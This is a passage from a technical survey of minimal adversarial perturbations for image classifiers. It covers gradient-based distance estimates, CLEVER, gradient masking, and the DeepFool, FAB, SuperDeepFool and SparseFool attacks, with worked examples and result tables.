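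Let N_R be the largest q-norm of the gradient of g within a ball of radius R around x. If x + r is in the ball, the change in the margin is the integral of the gradient's inner product with r along the line from x to x + r. By Hölder's inequality, this inner product is at least −N_R‖r‖ₚ, so the margin stays positive as long as ‖r‖ₚ is less than g(x)/N_R. This bound holds only inside the ball, so the guaranteed distance is the smaller of g(x)/N_R and R. Increasing R can lower g(x)/N_R, so the best R balances the two. With several classes, the guaranteed distance is the smallest one found across the competing classes.

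The formula is the first-order estimate with the gradient at x replaced by the largest gradient nearby, so the guarantee can never exceed the estimate. For a linear classifier the two are equal. In the first two examples above, the slope within a distance R of x is at most 1 + 0.4R, and the best R solves R = 1/(1 + 0.4R), which gives 0.766. This bound is valid but weaker than 0.854, because it applies the steepest slope to the whole path when the slope only reaches that value at the end.

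Calculating N_R is the hard part. Hein and Andriushchenko do it for the 2-norm and two kinds of classifier, kernel methods and networks with a single hidden layer. For the networks, they find the largest and smallest derivative each hidden unit can have within the ball and combine these into a bound on the gradient. They note that the technique would work for more layers, but the amount of computation increases rapidly. Their networks had 1,024 hidden units and a smooth version of the ReLU.

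Bounding the gradient over the entire input space takes less computation, since it requires only one calculation per network, but the bound is looser. An ideal robust classifier is almost constant over large areas with sharp transitions between them, and a global bound reflects only the transitions. In Hein and Andriushchenko's tests, the local guarantee averaged about 1.4 times the global one for a digit classifier trained without regularisation, and almost 8 times for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

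Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, apply the same argument to the infinity-norm, also for networks with one hidden layer. They let the derivative of each hidden unit take any value between 0 and 1, even if no input can produce that combination. Finding the largest gradient is then a quadratic problem, and they bound its solution with a semidefinite programme, a convex problem that standard software can solve. The bound is global because it does not depend on x, but training the network to keep it small makes it useful. Their handwritten-digit classifier had a test error of 4.2%, and they proved that no infinity-norm attack of size 0.1 could raise it above 35%.

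### CLEVER

None of these calculations extends easily to the deep networks used in practice. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore estimate the largest gradient instead of bounding it. They show that the guarantee also holds for ReLU networks, using one-sided directional derivatives where the gradient does not exist. Their score, CLEVER, uses Hein and Andriushchenko's formula with an estimate in place of N_R.

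The estimate relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The method samples batches of random points in the ball, computes the gradient norm at each point, and records the maximum of each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This distribution has a finite upper endpoint, and the fitted endpoint is the estimate of the largest gradient norm, as the systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. The method needs only forward and backward passes, so it works for networks of any design. Weng and colleagues calculated scores for large image classifiers such as Inception-v3 and found that they broadly agreed with the perturbation sizes found by strong attacks.

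However, the score can be too high, so it is not a guarantee. No sampled gradient can exceed the true maximum, and the fit can correct for this only if the samples represent the steep parts of the ball. Suppose the gradient is large only in a zone that fills one ten-thousandth of the ball. A thousand random points would all miss that zone about 90% of the time, and the fit would then describe the flat part and give too high a score. An attacker may well still reach the zone, because they follow the gradient instead of sampling at random.

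### Searching along the gradient

The linear step can have the wrong length, as in the three examples, or the wrong direction, as in the one-number network. Brau and colleagues correct the length by searching along the direction of the 2-norm step, straight against the gradient at x, for the first point where the margin is zero. The distance from x to this point, t(x), is an upper bound on d(x) if the pixel limits are ignored, because the point lies on the real boundary.

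The search starts with a long step and halves it a fixed number of times. It keeps the shortest of these steps that ends at a negative margin, then uses bisection to locate where the margin crosses zero. If the margin changes sign several times along the line, the search can miss the first crossing. Newton's method, which was also tried, has the same weakness. One version of the algorithm follows a separate line for each rival class and keeps the shortest result. A faster version follows only the gradient of g.

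They also prove how far t(x) can exceed d(x). Let p be the boundary point nearest to x. The proof needs two conditions:

- The gradients at x and p differ in direction by an angle of at most α.
- Within a distance d(x) of p, the boundary stays between two planes parallel to its tangent plane at p, each at a distance of β·d(x) from it.

The line from x must cross the boundary before it reaches the farther plane. Measured at right angles to the planes, this plane is (1 + β)·d(x) from x, so the distance along the tilted line is at most (1 + β)·d(x)/cos α. Brau and colleagues set β = cos 2α, which keeps the crossing within the area that the second condition covers. The distance then simplifies to 2 cos α·d(x). Writing ρ for 2 cos α, the result is

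t(x)/ρ ≤ d(x) ≤ t(x),

where ρ can be anything between √2 and 2.

A smooth surface looks flat from close up, so both conditions hold if x is near enough to the boundary. How near depends on ρ, since a ρ near √2 requires an almost flat boundary and a ρ near 2 requires an almost perfect direction. In the paper, the result holds within a radius equal to the ratio of the smallest gradient length to the largest curvature near the boundary, multiplied by the smaller of ½(1 − cos α) and 2 cos 2α. The radius is largest when these two factors are equal, at an angle α of about 43 degrees. There ρ is about 1.461, called ρ* in the paper, and the radius is about 0.135 times the ratio of gradient to curvature. For an input within this radius, the true distance is between 68% and 100% of t(x).

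This result is conservative. If the same limit on curvature holds all around x, the two bounds derived earlier place the true distance within 9% of the plain first-order estimate for every input inside the radius. For a linear step to be reliable under either result, the gradient must be large and the curvature small relative to the distance from the boundary.

The theorem also assumes that the margin is infinitely differentiable, that its gradient does not vanish on the boundary, and that it is positive outside some large ball, so that the boundary is bounded. Brau and colleagues concede that these assumptions do not hold in general for real networks, but argue that a network can be treated as a rounded version of a smooth function that satisfies them. That may be reasonable, but nobody has calculated the curvature of such a function for a real network, so the safe radius remains unknown.

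They estimated the radius from data instead. For a random 60% of each test set, they compared t(x) with the distance found by a long optimisation, and took the smallest distance at which t(x) was more than 1.461 times that distance. The estimated radius was 0.59 for the MNIST digits, 0.08 for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 0.13 for CIFAR-10 and 0.58 for German traffic signs. These values are between a fifth and a half of the average distance to the boundary, so the result covers only images that are unusually close to it.

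To test the estimated radius, Brau and colleagues ran four attacks, limiting each perturbation's size to t(x)/1.461. If the inequality holds, no such attack can succeed on an image within the radius. None did on MNIST or the traffic signs, but attacks succeeded on one such image in each of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Brau and colleagues conclude that the estimate is less accurate for these two datasets. The two images may have been outside the 60% used to set the radius, where worse cases are possible, or the long optimisation may have overestimated their distance.

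### Measured errors

The average distances in the same paper show how much the direction matters. The table compares three methods: the search along the gradient (the version with one line for each rival); DeepFool, which repeats the linear step from each new point; and the long optimisation, a penalty search that balances the length of the perturbation against the remaining margin and can take up to 10,000 steps for each weighting it tries. All distances are 2-norms. Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the scale of the inputs differs between datasets.

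| Dataset | Gradient line | DeepFool | Penalty search | Gradient line relative to penalty search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.645 | 1.707 | 1.325 | 1.24 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.740 | 0.549 | 0.416 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.093 | 0.723 | 0.493 | 2.22 |
| Traffic signs | 3.665 | 3.137 | 2.620 | 1.40 |

The distance along the gradient is measured to the real boundary, so the whole excess comes from the direction, apart from any first crossings that the search missed. On CIFAR-10, the gradient at x leads to a boundary point more than twice as far away, on average, as the one from the penalty search. On MNIST the excess is only 24%, and the single direction does slightly better than DeepFool. Depth may explain part of the difference, since the CIFAR-10 network has 32 layers and the MNIST network has five layers with weights. It can't explain all of it, because the Fashion-MNIST network has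 the same structure as the MNIST one and its excess is 78%.

The penalty search also produces only an upper bound, so the true ratios may be larger. On the other hand, images far from the boundary weigh most in an average, so the excess may be smaller for images near it. Brau and colleagues found that the gradient line was accurate for images near the boundary and that DeepFool was better for distant ones, as the theory predicts.

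Considering only the runner-up class can add further error. In the version of the search that needs less computation, this raised the average for the traffic signs, which have 43 classes, from 3.665 to 4.885. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes.

Balda and colleagues tested the plain first-order estimate, without any search, for the infinity-norm. They averaged g(x)/N over the test set for four networks and compared it with the perturbations from DeepFool:

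| Network | DeepFool, relative to the image | One-step estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers (MNIST) | 0.036 | 0.034 |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 0.077 | 0.061 |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers (CIFAR-10) | 0.006 | 0.002 |

The one-step estimate is close to DeepFool's on the small networks and about a third of it on the deeper ones. However, Balda and colleagues divide each DeepFool perturbation by the image's largest pixel value (its infinity-norm) and don't do this for the one-step estimate. The division hardly matters for digits, whose largest value is close to 1, but it makes the DeepFool figure somewhat larger for colour images. It is unlikely to explain a threefold gap, because the largest pixel value in each image would have to average about a third of the full scale. The last two estimates also have only one significant digit, so "a third" could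 be anything from a quarter to about 40%.

DeepFool's perturbations are longer than necessary, so part of the gap comes from DeepFool overestimating the distance. In the 2-norm tests by Brau and colleagues, DeepFool's average perturbation on CIFAR-10 was 1.47 times as long as the penalty search's. If the excess were similar here, the one-step estimate would still be only about half the true distance.

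In one study, the gradient direction gave distances that were too long on CIFAR-10, and in the other, the estimated distance was too short. Both results can hold if the margin usually flattens on the way to the boundary, as in the second example at the start of this section, because the linear formula then predicts a crossing well before the real one. This is only a likely explanation, since the networks and norms differ. The error matters less for ranking networks. The one-step estimate put Balda and colleagues' four networks in the same order as DeepFool did.

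### Convolutional networks with random weights

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that a single gradient step can be enough to change a network's decision. For a two-class convolutional network with random weights and any fixed input whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value, the step succeeds with probability at least 95%. Its 2-norm stays below a constant regardless of input dimension. A typical input of n numbers has a 2-norm of around √n, so the relative size of the perturbation shrinks as images grow. An earlier proof showed only that adversarial examples exist, at a greater distance, and gave no way to find them.

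The proof uses three facts, each of which holds with high probability. The size of the margin at x is at most some constant a. The length of the gradient at x is at least some constant C. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by no more than C/3. Following the gradient for that distance therefore lowers the margin at a rate of at least 2C/3, for a total of 4a/3. This is more than a, so the decision must change. (The proof for one straight step, instead of a path that follows the gradient, is more technical.)

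The third fact, about local linearity, also bounds the error of the first-order estimate. If the gradient changes by at most a third, the true distance is between 3/4 and 3/2 of the estimate. The change in the gradient tends to zero as the image gets larger, so the estimate becomes more accurate.

These networks differ from the ones in the experiments. Their weights are random, as they would be before training. Their depth is fixed, their layers cannot widen much from one to the next, and their activation function must be smooth, which excludes the ReLU. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for the ReLU. The proof does not cover training, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that trained networks can be much less linear.

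### Gradient masking

Training can even make the estimate useless. Under gradient masking, a network's gradients do not help an attacker find adversarial inputs, although such inputs exist. The estimate divides by the norm of the gradient, so a tiny gradient at x makes the estimated distance very large. For example, the margin 1 − 0.01t − 5t² has slope −0.01 at t = 0, which gives an estimate of 100, but the margin reaches zero at t ≈ 0.446. The curvature bound with M = 10 also gives 0.446, because it includes the second-order term that the linear estimate ignores.

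Some defences accidentally make the linear approximation inaccurate. Training a network to have small gradients at the training images is meant to move the decision boundary away from them, but Raghunathan and colleagues explain that the network can instead develop sharp curvature near those images, which makes the approximation meaningless. Adversarial training with one-step attacks has the same problem. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) cites a result that this training has a degenerate solution, in which the one-step attack fails because a linear function no longer approximates the network's loss.

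Saturation also causes error, as in the softmax example from the previous section. When the raw margin there is 20, the estimate from the probabilities is about 12 million times the true distance.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and proposes a metric that would help detect it, as validation accuracy does for overfitting. Currently, confirming suspected masking usually requires designing a stronger attack, which is slow.

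Gradient masking can mislead CLEVER as well as a single linear step, even though CLEVER uses gradients at many points. Goodfellow (2018) showed this in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, and objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that CLEVER uses logits, so saturated probabilities do not affect it, and that random samples from the surrounding ball are likely to include points outside the masked area. This reply is fair when masking is confined to the immediate neighbourhood of x, but CLEVER still gives no guarantee, because the chance of sampling outside the masked area depends on how much of the ball is masked.

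The reply also concedes that networks with a layer that has no useful gradient remain a concern. If a defence first rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels, the margin becomes a step function of the input. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so the first-order estimate is infinite. Random sampling does not help, since nearly every sampled point lies on a flat step.

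## Repeating the linear step: DeepFool and its corrections

If one linear step stops short of the boundary, an attacker can linearise the margin again at the new point and take another step. DeepFool repeats this until the label changes. It usually needs only a few steps, but the perturbation it finds is often larger than the minimum. FAB, SuperDeepFool and SparseFool keep the linear step and correct other parts of the procedure.

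### The algorithm

With two classes, DeepFool starts at x₀ = x and computes the margin g(xᵢ) and its gradient wᵢ at each point it reaches. In the 2-norm it then takes the dual step from that point:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − g(xᵢ) · wᵢ / ‖wᵢ‖².

It stops at the first point with a different label, adds up the steps, and multiplies the total by 1.02.

With more classes, each iteration compares all the rivals at xᵢ, as for linear scores. It then takes the dual step for the rival with the smallest ratio of score gap to the length of the gap's gradient. The nearest rival can change between iterations, and the loop ends at any label other than c. For other p-norms, the ratio uses the q-norm of the gradient and the step uses the general formula.

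Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that DeepFool needed fewer than three iterations to change the label. Researchers still use the method. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) measures worst-case robustness on ten-class networks with the 2-norm version, using the scores before the softmax, which avoids the saturation error described earlier.

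### The link to Newton's method

Newton's method finds a zero of a function of one variable by following the tangent line to where it crosses zero and repeating from there. In one dimension, DeepFool is exactly this method. An image has thousands of variables and g = 0 is only one equation, so the linear approximation to g is zero at infinitely many points, and DeepFool moves to the nearest one. Numerical analysts call this the normal flow method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also describe the two-class version as gradient descent with an adaptive step size.

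Take the margin 1 − t + 0.2t² from the previous section, which crosses zero at 1.38197:

| Iteration | t | Margin | Slope | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.382 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 1.3333 | 0.0222 | −0.467 | 0.0486 |
| 3 | 1.3810 | 0.0005 | −0.448 | 0.0010 |

The distance left after each iteration is roughly proportional to the square of the distance before it, because the error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance. But this margin flattens as t increases, so its curve lies above every tangent line, and each tangent reaches zero before the curve does. The points therefore never cross the boundary, and in exact arithmetic the loop would never end. Multiplying the total by 1.02 after the third iteration gives 1.4086, where the margin is −0.012 and the label has changed. After the second iteration, the same factor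 gives only 1.36, which is short of the boundary.

A program can instead apply the factor at every step. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari et al., 2025) does this to attack detectors that look for malicious messages inside a car. These detectors flag a message when its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, so the error minus the threshold serves as the margin. In the example above, applying a factor of 1.02 at each step gives the points 1.02, 1.3441 and 1.3821. The third point is just past the boundary, and the result is shorter than 1.4086.

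The opposite problem occurs when the margin gets steeper. For 1 − t − 0.2t², the first step lands at 1, past the crossing at 0.854. DeepFool's stopping rule ends the search there, and after multiplication by 1.02 the result is 19% too long. One more Newton step from t = 1 would have gone back to 0.857.

The iteration can also fail completely. For 1 − t + 0.3t², which never reaches zero, the first four points are 0, 1, 1.75 and −1.625. The slope is almost zero near t = 5/3, so a step from a nearby point can be very long in either direction. DeepFool therefore needs a limit on the number of iterations.

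The curvature bound gives a condition that rules this out. After a step of length s, the linear approximation of the margin is zero, so the real margin is at most Ms²/2 in absolute value, where M limits how fast the gradient changes. If the gradient's length is at least ζ along the way, the next step is no longer than Ms²/(2ζ). The steps therefore shrink faster and faster once one of them is shorter than 2ζ/M. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) uses this argument to prove that DeepFool converges to a boundary point. The proof requires the search to stay within a ball of radius less than (ζ/M)², but that can't be the right condition, because whether it holds depends on whether pixels run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. A radius proportional to ζ/M would avoid this problem. The theorem also does not guarantee that the boundary point is the nearest one.

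### The 2015 experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method and with the method of Szegedy and colleagues, which solves a series of penalised problems with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. The table gives the average 2-norm of the perturbation relative to the 2-norm of the image, and the time per image. The ImageNet times were measured on a graphics card and the others on a laptop.

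| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20, 110 ms | 1.0, 20 ms | 0.25, over 4 s |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.11, 50 ms | 0.39, 10 ms | 0.12, over 2 s |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023, 1,100 ms | 0.12, 180 ms | 0.024, over 50 s |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030, 220 ms | 0.13, 50 ms | 0.039, over 7 s |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027, 510 ms | 0.035, 50 ms | not run |
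| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019, 800 ms | 0.047, 80 ms | not run |

DeepFool's perturbations were 4% to 23% shorter than those from L-BFGS, and it ran at least 30 times faster. The fast gradient sign method's perturbations were 3.5 to 25 times longer than DeepFool's, but the comparison is unfair to the fast gradient sign method. That method changes every pixel by the same amount, which suits the infinity-norm and not the 2-norm. The comparison also used one ε for the whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so most images were changed more than necessary. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the infinity-norm for both methods, the ratio fell to between 1.9 and 3.

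They also showed that a poor estimate of robustness can mislead. They trained the Network in Network classifier further on fast gradient sign examples, then measured its robustness after each pass through the data. Estimates from the fast gradient sign method exaggerated the effect of this training and missed a loss of robustness after the first pass, which DeepFool detected.

In 2015, DeepFool's perturbations seemed close to minimal, partly because L-BFGS did no better. Longer searches, such as the penalty search by Brau and colleagues, have since found much smaller ones.

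### Why the result is not minimal

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the algorithm greedy and state that it may not find the optimal perturbation. Each step takes the shortest path from the current point to the linearised boundary without accounting for the distance from the original image, so nothing corrects a poor initial direction.

An input of two numbers shows the effect. Ignore the pixel limits and let

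g(z) = 1 − z₁ + ½ · max(0, z₁ − ½z₂ − ½).

At x = (0, 0) the margin is 1, the max term is zero and the gradient is (−1, 0). The first step goes to (1, 0), where the max term is active, the margin is 0.25 and the gradient is (−0.5, −0.25). The second step adds (0.4, 0.2) and ends on the boundary at (1.4, 0.2). The total perturbation has a 2-norm of √2, or 1.414, while the nearest boundary point, (1.2, 0.6), is at a distance of 1.342. DeepFool's perturbation is about 5% too long because its first step followed a gradient that no longer applies at the boundary.

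If the boundary is smooth and no pixel is at its limit, the perturbation to the nearest boundary point must be perpendicular to the boundary there. If it were not, a small move along the boundary would bring the point closer to x. In the example, (1.2, 0.6) is perpendicular to the boundary, while (1.4, 0.2) is about 18 degrees from perpendicular.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested both the length and the direction of DeepFool's perturbations on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-18 network, they shrank each perturbation gradually and recorded how often it still fooled the network. The rate should drop as soon as a minimal perturbation shrinks, but it dropped sharply only at about 90% of the original length. DeepFool had therefore gone further past the boundary than its 2% overshoot explains. To test the direction, they computed the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient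 at its end point. For a minimal perturbation, the two should be parallel, giving a cosine of 1. The average was 0.89 for LeNet, a small network, but only 0.14 for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for a wider 28-layer network.

### Exact projection within the pixel limits

DeepFool also ignores the pixel limits when it computes a step. Clipping the result afterwards can undo part of the change, as in the earlier example with x = (0.05, 0.5, 0.5) and w = (3, −4, 0). Hein and Andriushchenko solve the linear problem exactly with the limits included, for the 1-norm, 2-norm and infinity-norm, in about the time it takes to sort the pixel values.

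Define the room of a pixel value as the distance it can move in the direction that lowers the margin. This is xᵢ if wᵢ is positive and 1 − xᵢ if wᵢ is negative. In the 2-norm, each value moves by

|rᵢ| = min(μ|wᵢ|, roomᵢ)

for one number μ that all the values share. The linear margin falls by the sum of |wᵢ| · |rᵢ|, which has to equal g(x). This sum increases with μ, and it is a straight line between the points where some value runs out of room, at μ = roomᵢ/|wᵢ|. The algorithm sorts these points, finds the two between which the sum reaches g(x), and solves a linear equation there.

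In the example, the margin is 1, and the first two values have room 0.05 and 0.5, which they use up at μ = 0.0167 and μ = 0.125. The linear margin has fallen by 0.417 at the first of these and would have fallen by 2.15 at the second, so the solution is between them, where 0.15 + 16μ = 1. This gives μ = 0.0531 and the step (−0.05, 0.2125, 0).

For the infinity-norm, every value moves by min(t, roomᵢ), and the same kind of search finds t. In the example, 0.15 + 4t = 1, so t is 0.2125, whereas the formula without limits gives 1/7. The last line of the printed algorithm for this norm swaps the two signs, which would raise the margin, but the proof has them right. For the 1-norm, the algorithm moves the value with the largest gradient entry as far as necessary or possible. If that isn't enough, it goes on to the value with the next largest entry, and so on.

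If every value reaches its limit and the linear margin is still positive, the problem has no solution. This can happen wherever the gradient is very small.

For a network, Hein and Andriushchenko kept the linearisation at the original point, replaced the required fall g(x) with a variable, and used binary search to find the value at which the solution lies on the real boundary. They did this for every rival class and chose the smallest perturbation.

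### FAB

The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack combines this exact projection with a bias towards the original image. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes DeepFool as the closest earlier method, but notes that DeepFool does not favour points near the original image.

Let y be the current point. FAB computes the scores and gradients at y, finds the nearest linearised boundary as DeepFool does, and then projects two points onto it within the pixel limits. Write s for the step from y to its projection and s₀ for the step from x to its own projection. The next point is a mixture of the two results,

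(1 − α)(y + ηs) + α(x + ηs₀),

clipped to the pixel limits. The factor η is slightly above 1 and serves the same purpose as DeepFool's 1.02. The weight α depends on the two distances:

α = min( ‖s‖ₚ / (‖s‖ₚ + ‖s₀‖ₚ), α_max ).

As y approaches the boundary, ‖s‖ becomes small and so does α. The linear approximation is accurate near y but may be poor near the projection of x, which can be far from y. If the projection has no solution, FAB moves to the corner of the box where the linear margin is lowest.

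If the new point has a different label, FAB records it if it is the closest so far. FAB then takes a backward step, moving 10% of the way back towards x, and continues. The attack therefore keeps crossing the boundary at points closer and closer to x, while DeepFool stops after its first crossing.

In the two-number example, the projections of x and y coincide in the first iteration, and with η = 1.05 the point moves to (1.05, 0). In the second iteration, the formula for α gives 0.23, which the cap reduces to 0.1. The next point, (1.411, 0.233), is misclassified. Its 2-norm is 1.430, larger than DeepFool's, but after the backward step the third iteration reaches (1.366, 0.291), with a 2-norm of 1.397. After that, the part of the perturbation parallel to the boundary shrinks by about 17% per iteration. The mixing and the backward step each account for roughly half of this. After 12 iterations,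 the direction is accurate enough to give a perturbation within 0.1% of the minimum.

After the last iteration, FAB searches the line between x and the best misclassified point for the point where the margin is zero. Let A be the margin at x and −B the margin at the misclassified point. If the margin were linear along this line, it would be zero at a fraction B/(A + B) of the way back to x. FAB evaluates the margin there, replaces one of the two end points, and repeats the calculation, using three forward passes in total. The published formula has the wrong sign in its denominator. With A = 1 and B = 0.1, it would move the point 11% farther from x instead of 9% closer.

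FAB can also restart from random points at half the distance of the best perturbation so far. Croce and Hein use a backward step of 10% in all their experiments. They set α_max to 0.1 and η to 1.05 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and α_max to 0.05 and η to 1.3 for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. They use the same settings for all three norms, and the attack has no step size to tune.

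To find out which changes matter, they removed some of them in turn and attacked an MNIST network trained to resist infinity-norm attacks. Adding only the mixture to DeepFool lowered the robustness curve, and the backward step and the restarts lowered it further. With the same number of restarts, the attack was stronger with α_max = 0.1 than with α_max = 0, which removes the pull towards x.

Croce and Hein also prove that FAB's result, like the dual step, does not change when all the scores are multiplied by a positive constant or have a constant added to them. They therefore describe FAB as resistant to gradient masking. This is true when the gradients are merely small, but linearising the boundary does not help when the gradient is zero or points in a misleading direction.

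For datasets with many classes, FAB has a targeted version that always projects onto the boundary between the original class and one other chosen class. The first run targets the second most likely class, and each restart targets the next most likely. Scionis and colleagues point out that the target only guides the search, so misclassification into any other class still counts. With the ten most likely classes as targets, this version was almost always stronger than the standard one on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but weaker on MNIST. AutoAttack, a group of attacks with a fixed budget, includes FAB.

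### SuperDeepFool

SuperDeepFool corrects the direction more abruptly. It runs DeepFool from x to a misclassified point x̃, computes the gradient w of the margin at x̃, and replaces the perturbation x̃ − x by its projection onto the direction of w:

x + ((x̃ − x) · w / ‖w‖²) · w.

With several classes, w is the gradient of the gap between the scores of the original class and the class that DeepFool reached. The new perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary's tangent plane at x̃, and its length is the old length times the cosine of the angle between x̃ − x and the line along w. In the two-number example, DeepFool ends at (1.4, 0.2) and the projection gives (1.2, 0.6), the nearest boundary point. One projection is enough there because the boundary is flat between the two points.

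If x̃ lies exactly on the boundary, this is the same point as FAB's projection of x. SuperDeepFool moves all the way to this point, but only from a point at the boundary, whereas FAB gives it a weight of at most 0.1 in every iteration.

When the boundary is curved, the projected point can land on either side of it. If the boundary bulges towards x, the point is still in the original class, and DeepFool runs again from there. If the boundary curves around x, the point is past the boundary, so the loop ends with a perturbation that is slightly too long, which a line search can shorten.

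Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues define a family of attacks, SDF(m, n), that alternate m DeepFool steps with n projections. They compared several members on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Gradient computations | Median 2-norm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 14 | 0.15 |
| SDF(1, 1) | 22 | 0.13 |
| SDF(1, 3) | 26 | 0.14 |
| SDF(3, 1) | 30 | 0.11 |
| SDF(∞, 1) | 32 | 0.10 |

SDF(∞, 1), the version called SuperDeepFool, runs DeepFool until the label changes and then projects once. Its perturbations were a third shorter than DeepFool's, but it needed a little over twice as many gradients. Three projections in a row did worse than one, probably because each projection shortens the perturbation without regard to the margin, so repeated projections undo the progress of the DeepFool steps. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that projections alone either settle on a perpendicular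 direction or shrink the perturbation to zero.

They also added a line search to both attacks, which separates errors of length from errors of direction. The table gives the 2-norms on CIFAR-10 for a normally trained network and three networks trained on adversarial examples:

| Network | DeepFool | DeepFool with line search | SuperDeepFool | SuperDeepFool with line search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
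| Normal training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial, first | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Adversarial, second | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Adversarial, third | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

The line search shortens DeepFool's perturbations by 15% to 19%. The rest of the gap to SuperDeepFool comes from the perturbation's direction and varies widely between networks. When both attacks use a line search, DeepFool's perturbation is still 78% longer than SuperDeepFool's on the normally trained network, but only 9% longer on the third adversarially trained one. Adding a line search therefore improves DeepFool with only a few extra forward passes, but it doesn't correct the direction, which is the main error on normally trained networks.

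SuperDeepFool's perturbations are not perpendicular to the decision boundary either. The cosine between the perturbation and the gradient at its end point was 0.72 for ResNet-18 and 0.80 for the wider network, or angles of about 44 and 37 degrees. These angles are much smaller than DeepFool's, but a shorter perturbation probably exists for many of these images.

Even a perpendicular perturbation may not be the shortest. For the margin 1 − z₁ − z₂² and the starting point (0, 0), DeepFool reaches (1, 0) in one step. The perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary there, so the projection leaves it unchanged. But the boundary point (0.5, 0.707) is closer, at a distance of 0.866 from the starting point. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove convergence for the DeepFool steps and the projections separately, and leave the combined algorithm for future work.

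SuperDeepFool has no settings to tune. The main version is for the 2-norm and ignores the pixel limits until the end, when it clips the image. For the infinity-norm, the projection becomes

x + ((x̃ − x) · w / ‖w‖₁) · sign(w),

which is the dual step from x to the plane through x̃. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried this on two networks and consider it in need of a fuller evaluation.

### SparseFool

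Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, tested how much the pixel limits weaken the 1-norm version of DeepFool. On VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, the attack fooled the network on almost every image by changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. But the new values were often far outside the legal range. Clipping them to that range cut the success rate to 13%, and clipping within each iteration did not help.

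SparseFool uses the 2-norm to find the boundary and the 1-norm to decide which pixels to change. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Run the 2-norm version of DeepFool from the current point to a misclassified point x_B.
2. Compute the gradient w of the gap between the two classes at x_B. The plane through x_B perpendicular to w approximates the boundary.
3. Find the smallest 1-norm change that reaches this plane within the pixel limits.

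The last step needs no queries. The solver changes the pixel value with the largest entry in w to move the point towards the plane, then clips that value. If the point hasn't reached the plane, the solver excludes that value and continues with the one that has the next largest entry. Hein and Andriushchenko's 1-norm projection uses the same rule.

If the label has not changed after the three steps, SparseFool repeats them from the new point. The steps can fail because the boundary is flat only near x_B, and a 1-norm step can end far from x_B. To make success more likely, the attack can place the plane further out, through x + λ(x_B − x) with λ ≥ 1, where x is now the current point. A larger λ takes fewer iterations but changes more pixels. Modas and colleagues used λ = 1 for MNIST and λ = 3 for CIFAR-10.

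SparseFool fooled four ImageNet classifiers on every image, changing a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels and taking 5 to 10 seconds per image. On VGG-16 the median was 0.18%, or about 90 pixels, nearly five times as many as 1-norm DeepFool needed when it ignored the limits. The choice of pixels matters, since random changes to a similar number of pixel values fooled the same networks on only 10% to 18% of the images.

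SparseFool changes more pixels than necessary. On CIFAR-10 it changed a median of 1.07% of the pixels for one network and 1.27% for another, which is 11 to 13 pixels out of 1,024. The one-pixel attack, which uses an evolutionary search, needed only 0.15% and 0.2%, or about two pixels, but it took 103 and 167 seconds per image, compared with less than a second for SparseFool. Modas and colleagues explain that the 1-norm is only a substitute for the number of changed pixels, and that the linear approximation adds error unless the image is close to the boundary.

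The solver also accepts tighter limits, for example to make the changes less visible. For one ImageNet picture, SparseFool changed 0.23% of the pixels when they could take any value, 1.06% when each value could change by at most 30 on the 0–255 scale, and 4.3% when the limit was 10.

The same plan works for other kinds of perturbation. Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*, look for smooth changes, which resemble shadows more than grain. They also use DeepFool to find x_B and w, but move along a blurred copy of w. If v is the blurred copy, the step is

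r = (w · (x_B − x) / (w · v)) · v,

which reaches the same plane by a longer route. Ordinary clipping would create sharp edges, so they spread each correction over the neighbouring pixels.

### Queries per iteration

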